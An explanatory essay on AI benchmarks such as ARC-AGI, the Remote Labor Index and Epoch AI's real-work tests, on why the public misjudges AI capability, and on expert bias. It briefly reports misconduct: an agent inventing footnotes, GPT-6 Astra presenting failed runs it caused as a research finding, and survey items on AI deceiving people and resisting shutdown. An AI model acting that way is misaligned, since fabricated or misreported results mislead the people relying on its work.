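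Even allowing for the flaw, the designers' other prediction, about method, was wrong. The models found the answers with statistics learned from text, whether they relied on clues or on common sense. The clues also explain less and less of the later results. WinoGrande's makers filtered out many of them, yet Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, expected OpenAI's o1 and o3 both to ace the test.

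### The ARC-AGI series

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to prevent this outcome by testing for novelty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so that skill gained from extensive practice would not count. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one grid into another. The solver sees a few examples and must apply the rule to a new grid.

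Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for five years. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. The benchmark also had a validity problem, because programs that blindly tried huge numbers of possible rules had solved about half of the hidden puzzles in 2020. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that this approach could solve and required solvers to combine several rules. o3 scored 3% on it that May. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

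*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, explains that the first two versions of ARC-AGI tested static reasoning, while ARC-AGI-3 would require exploration, planning, memory and working out what the goal is. *Schema* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the objective by trying things. Later levels recombine the rules into harder puzzles. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the organisers hold back the rest.

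The scoring rewards taking fewer actions. The score for each completed level is based on the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the AI took, squared. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that the baseline human finished in 10 actions and the AI in 100, for which the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that completed every level but took twice as many actions as the human on each would score 25%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the leading models scored under 1%. The models may still have completed more than 1% of the levels, because a model that finished every level with far more actions than the human would also score close to zero.

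Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, in runs that ARC Prize verified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Which model is better at the test therefore depends on the set-up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported a score of 99.9% for an earlier model. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, that run also used an adapter, which carried the model's reasoning from one move to the next. MindStudio pointed out that ordinary products may preserve reasoning in the same way, but that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested without the adapter. Firestone's rule about equal constraints supports using the adapter when comparing models with people,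 who do not forget their plan after every move. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well a system does on ARC-AGI-3. A person sees shapes on a screen, while a model may receive a table of numbers and have to work out where the shapes are. To the extent that the paper is right, the low scores in March understated how well the models could plan. The paper also shows that test conditions can differ widely within one benchmark. In its hidden-set comparison, systems had one graphics processor, nine hours and no network connection, and the official score it reports there is 16.53. In its public-game comparison, commercial models ran without these limits.

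Critics of the series can fairly ask whether its organisers change the standard each time a model does well. The organisers gave a reason for each new version, and they were already building the third in late 2025, before any model had solved the second. But they also look for tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. It shows that such tasks exist, but not that AI fails at most things people find easy.

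MindStudio reported that ARC Prize described the result on the third version as a step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence. This matches the list of abilities that the organisers published before the benchmark's release. Given that list, they would now find it hard to deny that the models can explore, plan and work out a goal, at least within small games.

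### Tests closer to paid work

Another response to doubts about validity is to test AI on real work instead of puzzles that stand in for it. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The projects include game development, architecture, data analysis and video production. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work worth over $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. That averages at least 25 hours and about $580 per project. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the freelancer's.

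The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* attributes the failures to poor work on nearly half of the projects, incomplete work on more than a third, and basic technical problems, such as corrupt files, on almost one in five. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post in January 2026 that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". By the middle of the year, the best agents still succeeded on less than 5% of the projects, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

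Scores had risen sharply by November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hausenloy's statement was a fair reading of the index in January, but ten months later the index supported it less clearly. Fable 5.2 still failed more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out work that depends on talking with a client or belonging to a team.

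By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's expensive benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. That month, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested models on three tasks from the organization's own work and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions on the site were wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. A third, asked to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

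In October, Epoch AI ran a larger version with six models and 11 tasks, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders scored the work against the requirements a staff member would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

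That 65% is the average share of requirements met. Hong and colleagues counted every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

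Epoch AI's tasks have a selection effect similar to the one in ARC-AGI. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now uses models to automate part of that work for its staff. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the tasks that remained.

### How high scores and failed work coexist

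The simplest explanation is that a job has many parts and all of them have to be right. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task only 36% of the time. On a benchmark made of the same 20 parts as separate questions, the model would score 95%. This is only a rough calculation, because real errors are not independent and the last few requirements are often the hardest. But it shows how a model can look nearly perfect on one test and unreliable on another without either test being wrong.

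Benchmarks also favour self-contained questions with answers that are easy to grade. Ho argued in February that researchers need such questions to run benchmarks often and cheaply. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train their models specifically for a benchmark. In Epoch AI's tests, models did best at coding and data analysis, which resemble benchmark questions, and worst at open-ended work that required judgement.

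Combining many benchmarks does not remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on the method that Ho and colleagues published, in which a model *m* has a capability *C* and a benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method predicts scores fairly well, but it reduces each model to a single number. Ho and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The two were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's real tasks.

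Whether AI passes a test depends on the standard for passing as well as the task. Fortune (2026) described a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that graded AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7 (usable without edits) on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 (superior) never rose above 50%. Two managers could look at the same output and disagree about whether AI can do the job if one needs a usable draft and the other needs excellent work.

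Differences of this kind probably explain why Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of freelance projects but on none of Epoch AI's tasks. Epoch AI's tasks lean towards research and judgement, and a reviewer can fail a piece of work for missing a single requirement. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model with a 41.3% success rate would fail every task in even a small set like October's 11 only about three times in a thousand.

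The gap looks widest in research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent an AI training technique that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result is based on a single comparison paper, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would do on other research problems.

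### Accepting the test before the result

When someone dismisses a result, it is useful to ask whether they would have accepted the test before they knew the outcome. Nobody can consistently treat failure as evidence against an ability and success as no evidence at all. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has some ability and a 50% chance that it will pass a test of it. If a failure would lower the critic's estimate to 10%, a pass must raise it to 50%, because the two equally likely estimates must average to the original 30%.

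The more confident a critic is that a system will fail a test, the more the critic's view must change if it passes. Someone who is 95% sure that a system will fail, and would become one percentage point more sceptical if it did, must become 19 points less sceptical if it passes.

Pinker meets this standard on one point, because he distinguished avoiding blunders from approaching human-level intelligence before GPT-4, so he did not invent the distinction to explain away the model's success. By the same reasoning, the blunders could not have been much evidence that the models were far from human level.

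People sometimes discover a real flaw in a test after a machine has passed it. They should then be able to show the flaw to someone who welcomed the result, and should say they were wrong about the test before. Davis and Morgenstern did both in the case of the Winograd challenge.

The question applies equally to enthusiasts. Anyone who cited the Remote Labor Index in January, when the best agents failed almost everything, accepted it as a measure of AI's ability to do paid work, and should count 41.3% as substantial progress on that measure. Enthusiasts who now cite the 41.3% because it comes from real work can't easily dismiss Epoch AI's results, which also come from real work.

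## Why the public judges AI by older and weaker systems

Few people read benchmark results. Most judge AI by a chatbot they have tried, the summary above their search results, or a video of a program making a silly mistake. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had held senior AI posts at OpenAI and Tesla, argued that people's picture of AI had fallen far behind the best systems. Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes his post about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people had settled their opinion after one session with the free version of ChatGPT.

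Karpathy gave two reasons for the gap. Many people had only used free or outdated models. Even people who paid for the best models often used them for searching, writing and advice, where progress had been less dramatic than in programming, mathematics and research. He was describing reactions he saw online, and he is not a typical user, since he told a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents. But usage figures support both reasons, and experiments on how people judge a model by its answers suggest a third.

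### Old models in current products

Karpathy's example of a weak product was ChatGPT's voice mode. He wrote that it would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire program. Willison (2026) reported that the voice mode answered April 2024 when asked how recent its knowledge was. He concluded that it ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which was about two years old by then. A model's answer about itself isn't conclusive, but an older model would explain the poor performance. Willison thought few users would suspect this, because people expect an AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

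People who pay for access to better models may still not use them. Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to use a menu to select a reasoning model, the kind Benjamin Todd had used to answer Gary Marcus, and most didn't. After that changed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many of the subscribers who hadn't used one had no need to, since a recipe or a short email doesn't call for long reasoning, but they also didn't see what these models could do.

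People often cannot tell which model they are using. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up health information and plan a day out. The students relied on what they already believed about ChatGPT, Siri and web search. The researchers point out that companies put the same few models into many products under different names, which hides each model's origin and version.

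Many of them also thought that Copilot would give the same answer if they asked a question again later, as long as its sources had not changed. Anyone who believes this has little reason to retry a failed question after six months. The study is too small to show how common the belief is, but it suggests how an old impression can last through several generations of models.

For many Americans, the most familiar AI is the summary at the top of their search results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% of US adults read these summaries, while 49% use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). A search summary answers a short question in a few lines, so readers can't learn from even a perfect one whether an AI agent can work on a program for an hour without help.

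### Progress that most users don't see

Karpathy's second reason depends on how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely. This works well for programming, because developers can write tests that the code must pass, and for mathematics problems with a known answer. No program can mark a eulogy or career advice as reliably, so developers have to use human ratings or another model's judgement, which are slower or less dependable.

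Karpathy added a commercial reason. Businesses pay a lot for coding tools, so AI companies assign more staff to improving them. Both reasons fit Epoch AI's finding that models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work that required judgement.

Relatively few people use a chatbot for these tasks. The Information reported in 2025 that coding accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT use, compared with 36.9% of Claude use, though Claude had far fewer users. The ChatGPT figure understates how much people code with OpenAI's models, because many programmers use them through other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its newer figures have the same limitation, because they leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Guskin and Schreier's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports from Pew's data that searching for information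 was the most common use among US chatbot users.

Everyday questions can also become saturated, as benchmarks can. If a model from 2024 already suggested a decent restaurant or a polite reply to a landlord, the person who asked will notice little improvement from a much better model. Users who ask only such questions may reasonably conclude that AI has stopped improving, although they have only learned that older models were already good enough for what they wanted.

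Programmers can make the opposite mistake and overestimate AI after watching an agent fix a large program in an hour. Epoch AI's tests on its own work show that an agent that can do this can't necessarily run a research project or edit a newsletter just as well.

### How people generalise from one answer

Even a person with the best model sees only a small sample of what it can do and has to guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. They asked each participant how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

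Seeing whether one question was answered correctly usually did not change people's estimate of performance on another, randomly chosen question. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs of questions that would change people's estimates, and focused on those. They then used BERT to predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs. It predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate for the other question, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour did little to change people's estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise it.

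Language models routinely fail at easy tasks and succeed at much harder ones, so a viewer who judges a model by one video of a silly mistake will underestimate it on the harder tasks. Judging a person this way is sensible, because someone who can't name the colour of an object probably can't do advanced chemistry either.

The same habit can lead people to overestimate a model. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match but then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, people who saw the right answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

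Vafa and colleagues show mathematically why this matters when people choose what to use a model for. Let *h*(*x*|*f*) be the share of a person's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's performance in that person's hands is

Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

summed over all questions. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but here the mix depends on what the person believes about the model. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. If the same user decides that the second model is good at all mathematics and divides the questions equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers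 will be wrong. The second model can answer every question that the first can, and others besides, but its user still gets worse results.

To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched eight models' answers. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise, the score for one question is

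*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A higher *α* gives more weight to wrong answers, as a doctor would. When the two terms counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest average score of the eight models, 0.569 out of 1. When *α* was so high that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392.

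That reversal is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. The difference is only 0.013, the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think, and all eight models are now old. The judgements are stronger evidence because they came from people and don't depend on which model was best in 2024.

Other research finds that people treat a model too much like a person. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model.

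A newer experiment only partly fits this pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

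The participants had seen ten attempts in order of difficulty, followed by a summary of the results, so they could spot a pattern that someone who sees one failure on social media can't. In a follow-up analysis, errors on simple tasks seemed to matter more to people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, the same people Karpathy had in mind. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that analysis, so the finding needs a separate test.

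The bids also changed surprisingly little with the tool's success rate. A tool that works nine times in ten is worth $0.45 to someone who earns $0.50 when it works, and one that works half the time is worth $0.25. People who expected the same success rates when they used the tools themselves should have bid about $0.20 less for the worse tool, but participants bid only $0.06 less. Some caution made sense because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, but they bid much further below the value of the good tool than of the bad one.

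### What most surveys measure

These mechanisms make it plausible that the public underestimates AI, but they don't show by how much. Surveys could measure this if they included questions about how well people think AI works, but most are about whether people think it is good or bad. These two topics correspond roughly to effectiveness and valence in *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for analysing what people say about AI. Its third category is trajectory, or roughly where AI is heading.

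*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. The share who had heard a lot about AI had nearly doubled from 26% in 2022. About three in ten thought first of chatbots when they heard "AI", and 8% thought of robots or science fiction. About half did not use chatbots, and only 18% were very or extremely confident in their ability to use one. These figures measure familiarity, and somebody can hear a lot about AI but learn little about what it can do, especially if much of the news is about jobs or data centres.

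Pew also asked more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 AI experts the same questions. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Among experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Three-quarters of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. A third of the public was unsure.

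The large gap is not evidence that the public thinks AI is weak. A bus driver who believes AI will soon drive better than people may expect it to be bad for bus drivers. The experts also work in the field, and Yam noted that people who expected AI to do harm might have left it. When Pew asked the public how AI was being described, 36% thought people made it a smaller deal than it really was and 36% thought the description was about right, leaving at most 28% who could have thought it exaggerated.

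Yam explained that Pew keeps its questions at a "broad attitudinal level" because many respondents would not understand technical terms. This is a sound way to measure attitudes, which researchers elsewhere also concentrate on. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the views of the public with those of people who build or study AI, mostly on matters such as risk, copyright, and whether a model could be conscious or make art. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so many must have been both.

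Some people dislike AI even though they understand it. Axios distinguished "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots, from "resisters", who understand the technology, think they know where it is heading, and want no part of it. A survey that measured only whether people liked AI would put the two groups together.

### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about their knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The education researcher Punya Mishra reanalysed the public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and reported that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. But when asked what a chatbot does with a question, only 28% chose the answer marked correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in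 a database, 21% that it follows a script, and 6% that a human in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

The answer marked correct is incomplete. It is close to the idea that language models are "just autocomplete", which Zhicheng Lin lists as a misconception. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so people who chose the database were not entirely wrong about what they had seen.

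Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots look up their answers in a database will trust them too much, because they think the answers are verified facts. The same belief could make people underestimate AI, because a program that only looks things up could never find an unknown flaw in Firefox or prove a new theorem. The survey didn't ask about AI's abilities, so it can't show whether the belief has either effect.

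Questions about terminology can make people look more ignorant than they are. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that only 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that LLM stands for "large language model". Half of Searchlight's respondents knew that a "hallucination" is something an AI system makes up. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025, found that only about 40% claimed to know what the word meant. But many people evidently understand the problem without knowing its name, since 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounded definite, and 53% had seen this happen.

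### Quizzes about what AI can do

At least two surveys of US adults have tested the public's beliefs directly by listing tasks, asking whether AI can do them now, and marking the answers. Both show how hard it is to decide which answers are correct.

In July 2021 (13–15 July, according to GeekWire), the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, gave 1,547 adults a quiz of 20 statements to mark as true, false or "don't know". Only 16% passed, which required 12 correct answers, according to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*. DeCario (2023) concluded in *America needs AI literacy now* that most Americans were "AI illiterate". Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would pass about a quarter of the time, so respondents did worse than chance, partly because "don't know" earned no points.

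Some of the answers that were marked wrong look more accurate today. These include the beliefs that AI could write basic software by itself (held by 79% of respondents), that it could transcribe conversations as well as an adult (64%), and that it is a single program that can do many kinds of task, such as completing sentences and controlling robots (70%). DeCario said in January 2023 that AI programs were "savants" that could do only narrow, well-specified tasks. By then ChatGPT could write simple programs, translate, and answer questions on almost any subject.

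On these points the public's answers held up better than the institute's. The respondents may have assumed that computers could do most things and happened to be right a few years early, so their answers don't show that they understood AI better than the institute did. Even experts were unsure of some answers at the time. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had worked on a system that read chest X-rays about as well as radiologists did, but he didn't know whether to mark the statement about X-rays true or false. Such systems often did worse outside the laboratory.

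The second, more recent quiz is from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. In autumn 2025, the survey asked 2,000 adults when AI would be able to do various things, with "already can" and "never" among the options. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 of 16 items right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI could already translate correctly and recommend films. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down.

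At least on those two items, many people did underestimate AI. But researchers have observed both behaviours mainly in tests they set up for the purpose, so people who have used only a chatbot would have had little chance to see them. The answer key also treated the claim that AI could not run a successful company as correct, and that answer may become as outdated as the ones from 2021.

Karpathy's argument suggests that heavier users should know more about AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people with high scores used AI about as much as everyone else, although people with low scores were more likely never to have used it. Together with Searchlight's result for regular users, this suggests that using AI more often does little by itself to improve people's knowledge of it. Neither survey reports which model people used, so neither can show whether access to a better one would help. Finding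 out would require a survey that records which models people use and for what kinds of work, and compares their beliefs with up-to-date results.

### Forecasts of AI's importance

People can know little about today's models and still have firm views about the future. In spring 2026, panellists in the LEAP survey forecast how important AI would be by 2040. Each gave a probability for every level of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

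The Forecasting Research Institute reported a mean forecast of 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, the mean had risen by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but by only 0.07 for the public. The gap between superforecasters and the public had doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 of a level. News of recent progress may have reached experts and superforecasters but not the public. However, the question, which can't be settled before 2040, is about effects on society, so a person could also give a low answer because they expect laws, costs or public resistance to hold AI back.

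The public sometimes expects faster progress than experts do. LEAP's public panel expected slower progress on long software tasks than its experts did, but the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of adults in the autumn 2025 survey expected "expert-level AI" within two years. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The Future of Life Institute survey set a lower bar, a system as good as skilled experts "across a wide range of tasks", and told respondents that several companies were working on it. Even so, people who thought of AI as a glitchy chatbot would hardly expect it to reach that level so soon.

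### Crediting AI with too much

Some people think that AI can do more than it can. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 26% of adults agreed that generative AI can tell true from false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. About 18% believed that a well-written prompt would always get a truthful answer. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted the accuracy of language models at least somewhat on subjects such as health, law and elections. That level of trust can be reasonable, but only if people check important answers.

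The students in Seymour and colleagues' study often didn't check Copilot's answers. They trusted answers more when Copilot cited sources, but felt no need to read those sources. When they did check an answer, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording. Users who blame themselves for AI's failures can keep a high opinion of it, much as critics keep a low opinion by dismissing every success as a trick.

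*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls overestimating AI "over-perception" and underestimating it "under-perception". It cites one study in which unreliable AI advice made people a third as accurate but twice as confident. In another, people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even though it had beaten a human forecaster. The same person can make both errors, for example by trusting a chatbot's invented legal reference but refusing to believe that a related model can find security flaws.

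### The capability overhang

AI companies have a financial interest in the claim that people underuse AI because they underestimate it, since the remedy is to use more of what the companies sell. OpenAI makes this argument in its essay on the "capability overhang". It reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and argues that power users can do more valuable work as a result. It recommends wider access, which it provides through subscriptions and a free plan with advertisements.

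The sevenfold difference measures how much computing people use, which costs OpenAI money but doesn't necessarily benefit the users. A person who asks for a bad report to be redone ten times uses more computing than one who gets a good report on the first attempt. Better evidence would compare what people achieve. Anthropic, which also sells AI, found in March 2026 that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often, according to Axios. Practice may have taught them what the models could do. But people who get good results are also more likely to keep using a product, so some may have been better at it from the start.

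Although OpenAI has a commercial interest in its claim, Altman's figures do show unused ability, since most Plus subscribers were not using the reasoning models they had paid for. In other cases, the models lack the ability. Epoch AI's staff know the latest models well but still had to reject the models' work on every task, and more confidence in the models would not have changed that.

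## How expertise in one method can distort judgement of another

Specialists usually know more than anyone else about what AI can do, but most know one family of methods much better than the others. Some write symbolic rules by hand, for instance, while others train neural networks on examples.

Some people argue that expertise in one method skews specialists' judgement of others. Specialists learn their trade on problems that suit their own method. When a rival method appears, they judge it by its failures on those problems, or by how it performed when they last studied it. Their jobs, grants and reputations also depend on their own method. If all this is true, specialists' low opinions of rival methods deserve less weight than their other opinions.

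A specialist's prediction that a new method will fail is weaker evidence if specialists also predict failure for many of the methods that succeed. Suppose a new method has an even chance of failing, and a specialist predicts that it will fail. If specialists predict failure for 90% of the methods that fail and 30% of those that succeed, the chance of failure rises to 75%. If they predict failure for 80% of the methods that succeed, and still for 90% of those that fail, it rises only to 53%. Bias of this kind makes the prediction less informative, but doesn't make it a reason to expect success.

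### What strong chess players overlook

Chess is well suited to experiments on how expertise can blind someone to a better solution, because ratings measure skill precisely. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, the psychologists Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong players a position with two winning solutions and asked for the shorter one. All the players quickly saw a smothered mate, a famous sequence that takes five moves. The three-move solution was less familiar. Half of the International Masters found it, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the next level down. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the three-move solution found it.

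Weaker players also tried the altered position. Comparing the groups, Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. In an ordinary game, a player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating the expert.

Eye-tracking helped to explain the result. In an experiment first published in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect persisted when the familiar solution was no longer available. Bilalić and colleagues report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that players who had seen it then took 78 seconds to find the shorter solution, compared with 37 seconds for players who had never seen it.

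Strong players underestimated the effect. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

But the very best players resisted the effect, and every Grandmaster found the three-move solution, so the experiments don't suggest that people overlook more as they learn more. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. A familiar solution seems to keep people from finding a better one mainly when it works well enough that nothing prompts them to look further. If researchers behave in the same way, they will tend to overlook a rival method while their own is still making progress, and notice it once theirs clearly does worse.

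Bilalić and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism makes scientists and doctors discount evidence, but they did not test this. Choosing a chess move is also very different from judging another person's research, and the players' careers did not depend on the smothered mate.

Other chess research also suggests that expertise is narrower than it looks. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) found that players who specialised in particular openings solved problems from those openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger overall. An AI researcher may likewise know much less about a neighbouring method than the title "AI expert" suggests.

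### What changes when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

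After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by other researchers rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

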